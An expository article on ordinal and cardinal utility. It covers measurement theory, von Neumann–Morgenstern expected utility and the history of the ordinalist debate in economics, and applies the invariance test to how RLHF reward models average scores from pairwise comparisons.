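# Ordinal and Cardinal Preferences in AI Training and Decision-Making

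## Rankings, utility numbers and lotteries

Information about preferences can be ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal information shows how a person ranks options. Cardinal information also shows the relative sizes of the gaps between those options. The distinction comes from economics and measurement theory, and it matters for AI because developers often train systems on ordinal judgements and then do arithmetic that requires cardinal ones.

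Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. They usually assume that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other (the Bradley–Terry model). They then train a language model to earn a high average score over many prompts, although the people who gave the feedback said only which of two responses was better.

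*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that even a complete and error-free set of comparisons can lack information needed to choose between models. Suppose two people agree on which response is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. If one model does well on the prompts that matter to the first person and another does well on those that matter to the second, the two people want different models. Their comparisons are identical, so any procedure that uses only comparisons must select the same model for both, and one of them does not get the model they want. The proof does not estimate how often this happens.

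### Two kinds of utility number

A preference ranking must be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, treat these two conditions as the starting point for measurement of any sort.

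When the list of options is finite, such a ranking can be represented by numbers. The worst option gets any number, the next one up gets a larger number, and so on. These numbers are called ordinal utilities, and only their order carries information. Any strictly increasing transformation (a change of numbers that keeps their order but may alter the gaps) produces another set that represents the ranking equally well. With infinitely many options, a ranking may have no numerical representation, even if it is complete and transitive. This happens when options differ in two respects that both vary continuously, and any advantage in the first, however small, outweighs every advantage in the second, as the first letter of a word outweighs the second in a dictionary.

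Cardinal utilities permit far fewer changes. One may multiply all of them by the same positive constant and add the same constant to all of them, which is a positive linear transformation:

u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than 0.

Cardinal utility scales work like temperature scales. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. Subtracting one temperature from another cancels the added 32, and dividing one difference by another cancels the 1.8. So if the gap between Monday's and Tuesday's temperatures is twice the gap between Tuesday's and Wednesday's in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. Ratios of the temperatures themselves do change, since 20°C is double 10°C but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Cardinal utility therefore supports comparing the gaps between options, but not claiming that one option is twice as good as another.

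A list reading 10, 9, 0 might be ordinal or cardinal, depending on how someone arrived at the numbers, and readers can't tell which from the numbers alone. Narens (1981) makes the related point that anyone who assumes a particular type of scale for a variable is implicitly making empirical assumptions about it.

### One ranking, two decisions

Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and suppose someone represents this ranking with the utilities 10, 9 and 0. The person now has to choose between B for certain and a lottery, meaning an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. This lottery yields A or C with an even chance. Its average utility is

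0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5,

while B for certain has a utility of 9. A rule of choosing the highest average utility selects B.

Someone else represents the same ranking with 10, 1 and 0. These numbers keep the same order, so they work equally well as ordinal utilities. The lottery still averages 5, but B now has a utility of 1, so the same rule selects the lottery. The choice therefore depends on which set of numbers the decision-maker uses, and the ranking provides no basis for choosing between the sets.

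| Utilities of A, B, C | How they arise | B for certain | Even chance of A or C | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | Starting numbers | 9 | 5 | B |
| 23, 21, 3 | 2u + 3 applied to 10, 9, 0 | 21 | 13 | B |
| 10, 1, 0 | Same ranking, different gaps | 1 | 5 | Lottery |
| 23, 5, 3 | 2u + 3 applied to 10, 1, 0 | 5 | 13 | Lottery |

The transformation 2u + 3 never reverses the choice, and neither does any other positive linear transformation a·u + b, where a is positive. The probabilities in a lottery sum to 1, so the average of a·u + b over the lottery equals a times the average of u, plus b. Every option's average changes in this same way, and because a is positive, the averages keep the same order.

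Increasing transformations in general do not guarantee the same choice, although many of them preserve it. Squaring the numbers 10, 9 and 0 still puts B ahead of the lottery, by 81 to 50, and cubing them puts B ahead by 729 to 500. The lottery overtakes B only at the seventh power, by 5,000,000 to 4,782,969. An analyst who tried a few plausible rescalings and got B each time would not have shown that the ranking supports B.

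The ranking alone settles some choices between lotteries. An even chance of A or B has a higher average utility than an even chance of B or C under every increasing transformation, because both lotteries include B and A ranks above C. The ranking is not enough when a decision weighs a loss against a gain. Exchanging B for an even chance of A or C means a chance of rising to A and an equal chance of falling to C, and the ranking contains no information about how the rise compares with the fall. If C is set at 0 and A at 1, the only missing number is B's utility, which is 0.9 in one set of utilities and 0.1 in the other. The lottery averages 0.5, so B is the better choice under the first set and the lottery is better under the second.

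### How lotteries supply the missing number

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to obtain that number. As Quiggin (2002) describes in *Expected utility*, they proposed attaching a numerical utility to each outcome and evaluating an uncertain prospect by the mean of those utilities. Their theorem gives the conditions under which such numbers exist.

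The four conditions, usually called axioms, concern preferences between lotteries. Completeness and transitivity are the ranking requirements described above, applied to lotteries as well as sure outcomes. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some probability p makes "A with probability p, otherwise C" exactly as good as B. This rules out an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however tiny, is worth taking. Independence requires that parts shared by two options not affect the preference between them. Suppose a coin toss yields the same prize on tails whatever the person picks, and yields either lottery L or lottery M on heads, depending on their choice. Someone who prefers L to M should then prefer the coin toss that offers L.

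Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its average utility is higher. This function is unique up to a positive linear transformation, so it is cardinal. Conversely, anyone who always chooses the lottery with the highest average of some fixed utility function satisfies the axioms. The theorem doesn't guarantee such a function for people whose choices violate the axioms, as people's choices sometimes do. It also doesn't imply that anyone consults a utility function when choosing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose average it is legitimate to take.

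The construction can be shown with three outcomes. The best outcome, A, has utility 1, and the worst, C, has utility 0. Continuity implies that there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. B's utility is defined as p. Suppose another lottery gives A, B and C with probabilities q, r and s. Independence implies that replacing B with the lottery the person considers equally good produces a new lottery that they like just as much as the original. The new lottery gives only A or C, and its total chance of A is q + r·p, which is also the average utility of the original lottery. Since the person prefers a larger chance of A to a smaller one, ranking lotteries by preference gives the same order as ranking them by average utility.

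We can predict other choices from a single point of indifference. If the person is indifferent between B and a 90% chance of A with C otherwise, then an even chance of B or C is as good to them as a 45% chance of A with C otherwise. They should therefore prefer it to a 40% chance of A with C otherwise.

*Utilities*, an introductory text on decision-making, describes how an interviewer would find the point at which someone is indifferent between an option and a lottery. Alice ranks A above B and B above C. The interviewer offers her B or a lottery with 100 tickets, 50 for A and 50 for C. The interviewer then raises the number of A tickets if she takes B, lowers it if she takes the lottery, and asks again. Suppose she is indifferent at 75 A tickets. Her utility for B is then 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 6 on a scale from 0 to 8. The text describes this as Alice valuing B at 75% of A, which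 is correct only because both scales put C at zero. On a scale from 10 to 18, B would be at 16, which is 89% of 18 but still three quarters of the way from C to A.

Alice never states a quantity. She says only which option she prefers, or that she doesn't mind, as she would when ranking outcomes. The cardinal scale comes from asking her about lotteries, whose probabilities supply the numbers. If each question halves the remaining range, seven answers place her indifference point within one percentage point. Ordinal answers can therefore yield cardinal utilities when the options include lotteries, but no number of comparisons among sure outcomes would have located B on the scale.

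Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, class the construction as derived measurement because its numbers come from probabilities that are already part of the options. The statistician Leonard Savage removed that dependence in 1954. The options in his system are acts whose consequences depend on the state of the world, with no probabilities given. He derived both a utility function and a person's own probabilities from that person's preferences among acts.

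### Other cardinal scales, and why they can disagree

Lotteries are one of several sources of cardinal numbers. Another is to ask people directly to compare the gaps between options, such as whether the step from C to B is larger or smaller than the step from B to A. If the answers satisfy certain consistency conditions, the options can be assigned numbers whose differences match the reported order of the gaps. With a rich enough set of options, these numbers form a cardinal scale. One key condition in Luce and Suppes's 1974 account is that if the step from a to b is at least as large as the step from c to d, then the step from a to c is at least as large as the step from b to d. The scale records strength of preference, meaning how much better the person judges one option to be than another.

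When there are only a few options, ranking the gaps between them narrows down their utility numbers very little. *Basic Measurement Theory*, a technical treatment of scales, gives an example with three objects valued at 1, 1.5 and 3. Someone who knows only that the upper gap is larger can replace the 3 with any number above 2. With twenty or more objects, and no gaps vastly out of proportion to the rest, the order of the gaps restricts the values much more and comes close to a true cardinal scale.

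Trade-offs are another source of cardinal numbers. The value of a reward may depend on its size and how long it takes to arrive, so a larger reward might make up for an extra week's wait. The theory of such trade-offs, conjoint measurement, goes back to Gérard Debreu in economics and to Luce and John Tukey in psychology. Its main requirement is that the ordering on one component should not depend on the level of the other. For example, if a larger reward is better after one week, it should also be better after ten. With two components, preferences must also meet a technical cancellation condition. When these requirements hold, together with conditions that make the two components finely graded and commensurable, each option can be given two numbers, one for each component, whose sum matches the preference ordering. Both sets of numbers are cardinal and share a unit. Money is often one of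 the components, as in willingness to pay, the amount a person says they would give to get one option instead of another.

Another approach infers the size of the gap between two options from how consistently people choose between them. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner measured the distance between two sensations by counting the just noticeable differences between them. Luce and Suppes object that he gave no empirical reason for treating those steps as equal. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone put the idea in statistical form. He supposed that the impression a stimulus produces varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, and that a person picks the stimulus with the greater impression at the time. If people pick y over x 84% of the time, the average gap between the impressions is one standard deviation of their difference; at about 98% it is two. The scale's unit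 is therefore the amount of noise in the judgements, which is not constant. In experiments where people had to identify a stimulus, its estimated spread was about three times as large with seven possible stimuli as with two. Luce and Suppes think this casts doubt on whether the quantity in Thurstone's model has any simple, fixed meaning.

These scales can all be cardinal and agree on which option is best, yet disagree on the size of the gaps between options. If two scales put the same options in the same order, one is an increasing transformation of the other. As Luce and Suppes point out for a case from physics, nothing more follows without a further assumption about how the two structures interlock. In physics, that assumption is often an experimental law. For example, the scale for mass that comes from combining volumes fits with the one that comes from trading volume against density because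 a law that physicists can check connects them. No comparable law guarantees that a person's willingness to pay for things is proportional to the risks the person would run for them.

The discrepancy can be large when the scale is money. Suppose a person would pay $100 for A, $36 for B and nothing for C. On the money scale, B is 36% of the way from C to A, and an even chance of A or C has an average value of $50, well above B. But an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has many. *Utilities* illustrates this with a utility equal to the square root of the sum of money. If this person's choices between lotteries follow that rule, the utilities are 10, 6 and 0. B is then 60% of the way from C to A, the lottery averages 5, and the person prefers B. The dollar figures are accurate and fully cardinal, but comparing the average dollar values of B and the lottery predicts the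 wrong choice.

People's judgments about the size of differences can also disagree with their choices between lotteries. A person might say that B is much closer to C than to A, and still choose B over an even gamble between A and C because they dislike risk. Whether that is a mistake is debatable, but the two answers are consistent, since one is about the size of gaps and the other about willingness to gamble. How often people choose one option over another differs from both of these measures. Almost everyone will pick a paragraph without a spelling mistake over the same paragraph with one, though hardly anyone thinks the mistake matters much. A 60 to 40 split between two pieces of medical advice may concern something very important, where the better answer is hard to recognise.

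Ordinal and cardinal information can therefore be confused in two ways. A person may treat a ranking as a quantity, as in the A, B, C example, where the gaps came only from the notation. Or a person may use one cardinal scale in place of another, as when dollar figures stand in for attitudes to risk. This second error is harder to notice because the gaps do measure something. The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* says that the lottery scale is cardinal only because of its connection with the probabilities in lotteries, and is "not cardinal utility in any other context". The second error also resembles the first. Without evidence of a law connecting willingness to pay with choices under risk, the dollar figures fix the lottery utilities only up to an increasing transformation, so they are only a ranking for the purpose of choosing between lotteries.

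### The invariance test

The standard for detecting both errors comes from a dispute in psychology. From 1932 to 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated whether human sensation could be measured, and failed to agree. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by classifying scales according to the transformations under which they remain valid. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, remains valid under any increasing transformation. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or cardinal utility, remains valid only under positive linear transformations. A ratio scale, such as length, has a natural zero and remains valid only under multiplication by a positive number.

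From this he drew the rule that a statistic is appropriate to a scale if it is invariant under the transformations the scale permits. The median is appropriate for ordinal data because the middle item stays in the middle under any change to the numbers that preserves their order. If A is ranked above B and B above C, then B is the median under every numbering that respects the ranking. The mean is not appropriate, because B can fall above or below it depending on the numbers chosen. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, the mean is 6.3 and B is above it; with 10, 1 and 0, the mean is 3.7 and B is below it. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the principle with inches and centimetres. Both are legitimate ways to record a length, so a conclusion should not depend on which one the investigator used.

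*Basic Measurement Theory* extends the rule from statistics to statements. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of its numbers. A conclusion about preferences is therefore warranted only if it holds under every transformation that the collected data allow.

Whether a claim is meaningful depends on the whole statement, not on which arithmetical operations it uses. The claim that January was warmer on average than February is meaningful. It involves addition and division, but converting the temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change whether it is true. The claim that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than the maximum of a third day is not meaningful, because its truth can depend on where the scale places zero. If the maximums are 1, 2 and 2, the first two add up to 3, which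 exceeds the third. Raising the zero point by 1 changes the values to 0, 1 and 1, and the sum no longer exceeds the third. Cardinal utility likewise permits comparisons of averages, but a comparison of totals fails if one total has more terms than the other, because the arbitrary constant is added more times to that side.

The rule has always had critics, and Stevens himself was not strict about it. He wrote that most scales used in psychology were ordinal and that researchers computed means on them anyway. He allowed this a "pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results, and he thought outlawing it would probably serve no good purpose. But he added that such means are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, so a defence of the practice needs some evidence about the size of the steps. A conclusion that fails the test may still be true, but the data alone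 do not support it, and anyone who relies on it is also relying on something else. Passing the test may not be enough either, since *Basic Measurement Theory* concedes that one can treat invariance as necessary for meaningfulness but not sufficient.

We can apply this test to two claims from AI training. Suppose a reward model is trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and it scores one response higher than another. The claim that the first response is better holds under every increasing transformation of the scores, so comparisons are the right kind of evidence for it. Now suppose model X has a higher average score than model Y over two prompts because it wins the first by 3 points and loses the second by 1. Since nobody compared responses across the two prompts, we can apply a different increasing transformation to the scores for each prompt. If we stretch the scores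 on the second prompt so that the gap of 1 becomes a gap of 5, Y has the higher average. A developer can rule out this stretching by assuming that how often one response is chosen over another determines the gap between their scores, as the Bradley–Terry model does. The conclusion that X is better then depends on assuming that these gaps are the right ones to average.

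## How economics came to keep both kinds of utility

### Utility as a quantity

Mathematicians who studied gambling made the earliest attempts to average utilities. In 1657 Christiaan Huygens took the fair price of a gamble to be its average payoff. If someone hides 3 shillings in one hand and 7 in the other, he reasoned, the chance to pick a hand is worth 5. *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (Moscati, 2023) describes a coin game that caused trouble for this rule. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins 1 écu if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each toss on which the game could end adds half an écu to the average payoff, so the average is infinite. Yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play.

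The Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested in 1728 that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. One of his proposals was to average the square root of the prize instead of the prize itself, which makes the game as good as a sure 2.9 écus. Ten years later Daniel Bernoulli assumed that the value of an extra coin is inversely proportional to how much a person already has, which makes utility logarithmic. Averaging the logarithm of the prize makes the game as good as a sure 2 écus. Money, its square root and its logarithm all rank sums of money in the same order, so to price the game Cramer and Bernoulli needed the sizes of the gaps in utility between sums as well as their ranking.

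Jeremy Bentham wanted to use utility to judge laws rather than gambles. He treated pleasures as quantities and proposed the faintest pleasure a person can notice as their unit. In the 1870s, William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras made utility the basis of a theory of prices. Their central idea was marginal utility, the extra utility a person gets from one more unit of a good. They assumed that marginal utility shrinks as the person acquires more of the good.

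Economists often call Jevons, Menger and Walras cardinalists. Moscati, in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, argues that they wanted a stronger kind of measurement. The prevailing view from 1870 to 1910 was that measuring a quantity meant finding how many units it contains, as with length. A modern cardinal scale does not allow this, because its zero is arbitrary. Nobody found a unit of utility, and Moscati adds that the three men's economic practice did not fit the view of measurement they professed.

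### Why demand needs only a ranking

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto concluded in the 1900s that the theory of demand could do without such a unit. His proof was in a mathematical appendix, and many readers missed its importance. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I* (1934), the British economists Hicks and Allen restated the proof in words and rebuilt the theory around it. An economist could number the successive positions in a person's ranking of baskets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and nothing in the person's behaviour would show that one series was more accurate than the other.

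Suppose a loaf of bread costs $1, a cheese costs $2, and a shopper with $12 ranks baskets by the number of loaves multiplied by the number of cheeses. The table lists some baskets that cost $12 and gives this product and two increasing transformations of it for each.

| Loaves, cheeses | Product | Product squared | Square root of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 10 | 100 | 3.16 |
| 4, 4 | 16 | 256 | 4.00 |
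| 6, 3 | 18 | 324 | 4.24 |
| 8, 2 | 16 | 256 | 4.00 |
| 10, 1 | 10 | 100 | 3.16 |

The shopper buys six loaves and three cheeses whichever column we use, even if we allow fractions of a loaf or a cheese. Any other increasing transformation would give the same result, because the highest number stays highest. If prices or income change, the new purchase is also the same under all three columns. An economist therefore cannot find out which column is right by watching what the shopper buys.

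Marginal utility does depend on the column. Suppose the shopper has three cheeses and goes from six loaves to seven, and then to eight. The product rises by 3 each time. Its square rises by 117 and then by 135, and its square root by 0.34 and then by 0.32. Marginal utility is therefore constant for the product, increasing for its square and diminishing for its square root, although the shopper's preferences are the same in all three.

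Hicks and Allen replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of one good that just makes up for losing a little of another. Suppose a shopper has six loaves and three cheeses, and ranks baskets by the number of loaves times the number of cheeses, here 18. If the shopper gives up a loaf, 0.6 of a cheese makes up for it, since 5 × 3.6 = 18. Giving up a second loaf takes a further 0.9 of a cheese, since 4 × 4.5 = 18. These amounts are the same for every utility function that ranks the baskets in the same order, because baskets that tie under one tie under all of them. Hicks and Allen could therefore replace the principle that marginal utility diminishes with the principle that this compensation grows. Since the compensation is measured in cheese, economists can ask how fast it grows without mentioning utility.

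Hicks, who wrote the non-mathematical half of the work, admitted that economists could have kept the old vocabulary by speaking only of ratios of marginal utilities. He advised against it because the two terms of the ratio have "an almost irresistible tendency to wander apart", so even careful writers would end up discussing one marginal utility on its own.

Economists gave up some established concepts. Pareto and Francis Edgeworth had called two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if more of one lowers it. If utility is the product of loaves and cheeses, more cheese raises the marginal utility of loaves, so the goods are complementary. If utility is the logarithm of that product, more cheese has no effect on the marginal utility of loaves. If it is −1 divided by the product, more cheese lowers it, so the goods are competitive. All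 three functions rank the baskets identically, so the classification depended on the choice of function rather than on the shopper's preferences.

### Lange's way back to quantities

The result covers choices among baskets whose contents are certain, and it does not establish that people's preferences consist only of a ranking. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) separates three claims that ordinalists usually treated as one: that utility numbers merely represent preferences, that preferences merely rank options, and that choices reveal only this ranking. Someone can accept the first claim and still hold that the preferences being represented vary in strength.

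Pareto had remarked that a consumer might know whether switching from one basket of goods to another brings a greater gain than switching between two other baskets, but he set such comparisons aside as too imprecise for science. In 1934 the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that anyone who can rank changes in this way has a cardinal utility function. For example, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, the utilities 10, 9, 0 and 10, 1, 0 both fit. If the person adds that the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A, only the first set fits. Lange's sketch of a proof was unsound, but in 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt gave axioms that do imply a cardinal scale.

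*How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati, 2013) traces cardinal utility in the current sense to the ordinal revolution, mostly to the arguments of 1934 to 1938. Earlier writers had wanted a unit of utility, which is a stronger requirement. The usual story, in which economists first had cardinal utility and then gave it up for ordinal utility, therefore has the order wrong.

Allen replied to Lange in 1935 that the new assumption "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice". It could rest only on introspection or on questioning people. Paul Samuelson stated the conditions for cardinality correctly but doubted that people's comparisons meet them, because how large a change seems may depend on the starting point. Neither reply shows that preferences do not differ in strength. Lionel Robbins, who had attacked cardinal utility in 1932, later admitted that he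 could judge differences in the strength of his own preferences. The Mises Institute's *Utility Theory* recounts his example: his preference for a Rembrandt over a Holbein was far weaker than his preference for a Holbein over a Munnings. An ordinalist could answer only that no choice among the three paintings would reveal this difference.

A ranking settles some comparisons of utility differences. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then the difference between A and C is larger than the difference between A and B under every increasing transformation of the utility function, because the first difference includes the second. Baccelli (2023) argues from facts of this kind, in *Ordinal utility differences*, that differences are not wholly undefined under ordinal utility. But a ranking cannot settle Robbins's comparison, which is between two adjacent differences, such as the one from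 C to B and the one from B to A.

Allen's claim about choice was also too strong. In 1955 the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet described a housewife who owns a toaster and a floor waxer and may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. This ordinary choice is evidence about which improvement is larger. Baccelli and Mongin find this the most convincing of Suppes's attempts to base strength of preference on choices. The method assumes that the usefulness of one appliance doesn't depend on which others she owns. A decade after describing it, Suppes still knew of no experiment that had tried it.

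### What did the lottery index measure?

By the early 1940s few economists still defended Bernoulli's practice of averaging the utilities of a gamble's possible outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern revived it in 1944 by deriving a cardinal index from preferences between lotteries. Hicks had predicted ten years earlier that an approach based on ranking preferences would transform the theory of risk. It did, but ranking lotteries produced a cardinal measure of the kind he had removed from the theory of demand.

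Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used the index in 1948 to explain why people buy insurance. Suppose someone has $10,000, faces a 1% chance of losing it all, and has a utility equal to the square root of money. Their average utility is 99, the same as for a sure $9,801, so they would pay up to $199 to insure against an average loss of $100. They would pay more than the average loss because their utility curve flattens as wealth rises. To explain why people buy lottery tickets at poor odds, the curve has to steepen. Because many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, Friedman and Savage inferred that the curve flattens over one range of wealth and steepens over another. Whether the curve flattens therefore has consequences for what people buy, unlike in the bread and cheese example, where it was a matter of notation.

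Samuelson was a leading critic of expected utility theory. He objected to the theory of choice itself, especially the independence axiom. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (Cunningham, 2017) quotes him as saying that "there's as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal". *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016) follows the correspondence in which Savage, Friedman and Jacob Marschak tried to change his mind. They had succeeded by 1952, but the question of what the theory's utility numbers meant remained open.

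In *The Meaning of Utility Measurement* (1953), Armen Alchian treated utility as any set of numbers that lets an observer predict a person's choices, on the rule that the person will choose the option with the largest number. He considered it irrelevant whether the numbers matched any feeling of satisfaction. The best argument for this position is that it assumes nothing the data can't show. Its drawback is that the numbers then can't be used to draw conclusions about how much anyone gains.

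William Baumol called the index "the cardinal utility which is ordinal", and in one sense he was right, because any increasing transformation of the average utilities preserves the ranking of lotteries. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. B for certain then beats an even chance of A or C by 0.6 to 0.5, and if we square these two averages, B still wins by 0.36 to 0.25. But if we square the utilities of the outcomes before averaging, B has 0.36 and the lottery has 0.5, which predicts the wrong choice. Baccelli and Mongin call the utilities of outcomes relatively cardinal, meaning that they are unique up to a positive linear transformation as long as we average them. They think much of the post-war confusion came from overlooking that condition.

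The sharper disagreement was over strength of preference. The title of Daniel Ellsberg's 1954 article, "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'", points to the question of whether the new index measured what the older economists were looking for.

There is a good argument that it had. Suppose Robbins holds a ticket that pays a Holbein if a coin lands heads and a Munnings if it lands tails. He may improve the heads prize to a Rembrandt or the tails prize to a Holbein. Both improvements have the same chance of mattering, so it seems natural to pick the larger one. By his own account that is the step from the Munnings to the Holbein, and if he takes it he has a Holbein for certain. The algebra agrees. Preferring an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x means that

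½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x),

which rearranges to

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

Choices between lotteries thus appear to rank the gaps that Allen had said no choice could reveal.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned against this inference in *Games and Decisions* (1957). A collector who judges the two steps between the paintings equal may still take the sure Holbein out of caution. The index would then place the Holbein above the midpoint, say at 0.7, and the extra 0.2 would reflect dislike of risk. In Baccelli and Mongin's account of the warning, the axioms cover only preferences between lotteries, so the rearranged inequality describes only attitudes to risk unless someone adds axioms about strength of preference.

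Defenders of the link can accept the logic and add axioms requiring that a person faced with two equally likely improvements always chooses the one they judge larger. The lottery index and the strength-of-preference scale would then coincide, up to a positive linear transformation. Mathematicians have worked out such conditions in detail, but Baccelli and Mongin leave open whether the conditions are plausible. One could test them by asking the same people to choose between lotteries and to compare the strength of their preferences. The collector who takes the Holbein out of caution fails the requirement without violating any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so rationality as they defined it does not guarantee the link.

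Suppes was among those who too quickly treated choices under risk as a measure of how strongly people prefer things. With Donald Davidson and Sidney Siegel, he ran an experiment, published in 1957, to measure utility from gambles for small sums. They needed an event that people treated as having an even chance, but their subjects had preferences between heads and tails and between odd and even numbers. They finally used a die with the nonsense syllable ZEJ on some faces and ZOJ on the others. Suppes later acknowledged that the data were inconclusive. Better data could have tested whether people choose consistently between gambles, but not whether the differences in measured utility matched strength of preference.

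He was also interested in inferring gaps in utility from how often a person picks one option over another. Savage gave a counterexample in a letter to Luce. A boy can hardly decide between a pony and an ordinary bicycle but leans slightly towards the pony. He can hardly decide between the pony and a better bicycle but leans slightly towards the bicycle. He picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If each slight leaning means choosing one option 52% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model adds the two small gaps and predicts that he will pick the better bicycle over the ordinary one about 54% of the time, but he always picks it. The two bicycles are easy to compare and the pony is hard to compare with either, so the frequencies partly reflect how hard the options are to compare.

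Cardinal utility still has defenders. In *In Defense of Cardinal Utility*, David Friedman suggests bribing a man to eat chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla, then pistachio instead of chocolate, and comparing the bribes. He calls this evidence, not proof, because the flavour might affect how much the man values money. He also appeals to introspection: his preference between ice creams feels far weaker than his preference for his house not burning down. Finally, he argues that an imperfect theory of risky choice is better than ordinal utility, which he says gives no knowledge of such choices. That last claim is slightly too strong, because a ranking is enough to choose between lotteries when one is better than the other at every level. His other two arguments make it hard to maintain that comparisons of preference strength are meaningless, but they do not show that measuring relative strengths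 by bribes, feelings and gambles would give the same results.

### The division of labour

The dispute peaked in the early 1950s and ended within the decade, according to *Cardinalist manifesto*, a history of the debate. The ordinalists had won for choices under certainty, and textbooks came to present cardinal utility as unnecessary for describing behaviour. For choices under risk, expected utility became the dominant theory and remained so until at least the 1990s. Experimental evidence against it has accumulated since the 1970s, but Moscati notes that no rival theory has been as widely accepted and that it is still the main model in fields such as finance and game theory.

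The two kinds of utility can describe the same person. Any column of the bread and cheese table is enough to predict what the shopper buys at the grocer's, but predicting their choices between gambles requires some evidence of how they deal with risk.

Economists treated welfare as a separate problem. Dennis Robertson's 1954 lecture, translated as *La utilidad y ¿qué más?* (1956), divided the dispute over utility into three fields, the first of which was consumer choice under certainty. Arthur Pigou had derived economic policy from the aim of maximising the real value of a society's income. Hicks found most of Pigou's conclusions easy to accept but the grounds for them troublesome. The lottery index did not solve this problem, because it gives each person a separate scale. An analyst can double the unit for one person and not for another, so the index does not make gains to different people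 comparable. Gabor and James (1979), in *On Measuring Utility*, called the doctrine that utility is unmeasurable a belief rather than an established fact, but they too ruled out measuring differences between one person's satisfaction and another's.

Lange, who had argued for cardinal utility in 1934, did not use it in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1942). He defined maximum welfare as a state in which nobody's utility can rise without somebody else's falling. That definition passes the invariance test even for ordinal data, because it stays the same if we apply a different increasing transformation to each person's utilities. But it can't be used to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

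## When mixing misled economists and when it did no harm

Economists went on writing down specific utility functions after they had agreed that demand needs only a ranking. A common one gives a household's utility as

u = x^0.3 · y^0.7,

where x is the amount of food it buys and y is the amount of everything else. The powers make it look as if someone had measured how fast satisfaction grows. To predict purchases, an economist looks for the point at which the last dollar spent on food adds as much utility as the last dollar spent on other things. For this function, the household reaches that point when food takes 30% of its budget. With $200 to spend it buys $60 worth of food, which is 20 units at $3 each or 15 units at $4.

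As with the loaves and cheeses, any increasing transformation of u predicts the same purchases. Economists usually take the logarithm because it turns the product into a sum, which is easier to differentiate.

The same model also gives a measure of welfare that passes the invariance test. If the price of food rises from $3 to $4, the household needs $218.03 to be as well off as it was with $200, because (4/3)^0.3 is about 1.09. That compensation of $18.03 depends only on which baskets the household considers equally good, so it is the same under every increasing transformation. The percentage fall in utility is not, because without compensation the household's utility falls by 8.3% according to the formula above and by 15.9% if we square the formula. An economist who reported that the price rise had destroyed 8.3% of the household's utility would be reporting a number that depends on an arbitrary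 choice of formula.

### One number for risk, time and inequality

Much of economics uses the constant-relative-risk-aversion function,

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption, and the positive number γ (gamma) sets how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. Each doubling of consumption divides marginal utility by 2^γ. The name describes how someone with this utility function treats gambles. They would give up the same percentage of their wealth to avoid a gamble that would raise or lower it by 10%, however rich they were.

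Economists average this function over the outcomes of a gamble and sum it over the years of a person's life. In welfare work, they also sum it over different people. All three calculations depend on the gaps between utilities, which are set by a single value of γ.

| γ | Sure income as good as an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 | Value today of preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years | Loss to a richer person that $1 for someone with a quarter of their income would justify |
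|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70,711 | $138,000 | $4 |
| 2 | $66,667 | $19,100 | $16 |
| 4 | $60,571 | $363 | $256 |

The values for future damage assume that consumption grows by 2% a year and that delay does not matter in itself. After a century, consumption is 7.24 times as high, so an extra dollar is worth 1/7.24^γ as much as it is today. The transfers are small, so a dollar is worth 4^γ times as much to the poorer person as to the richer one.

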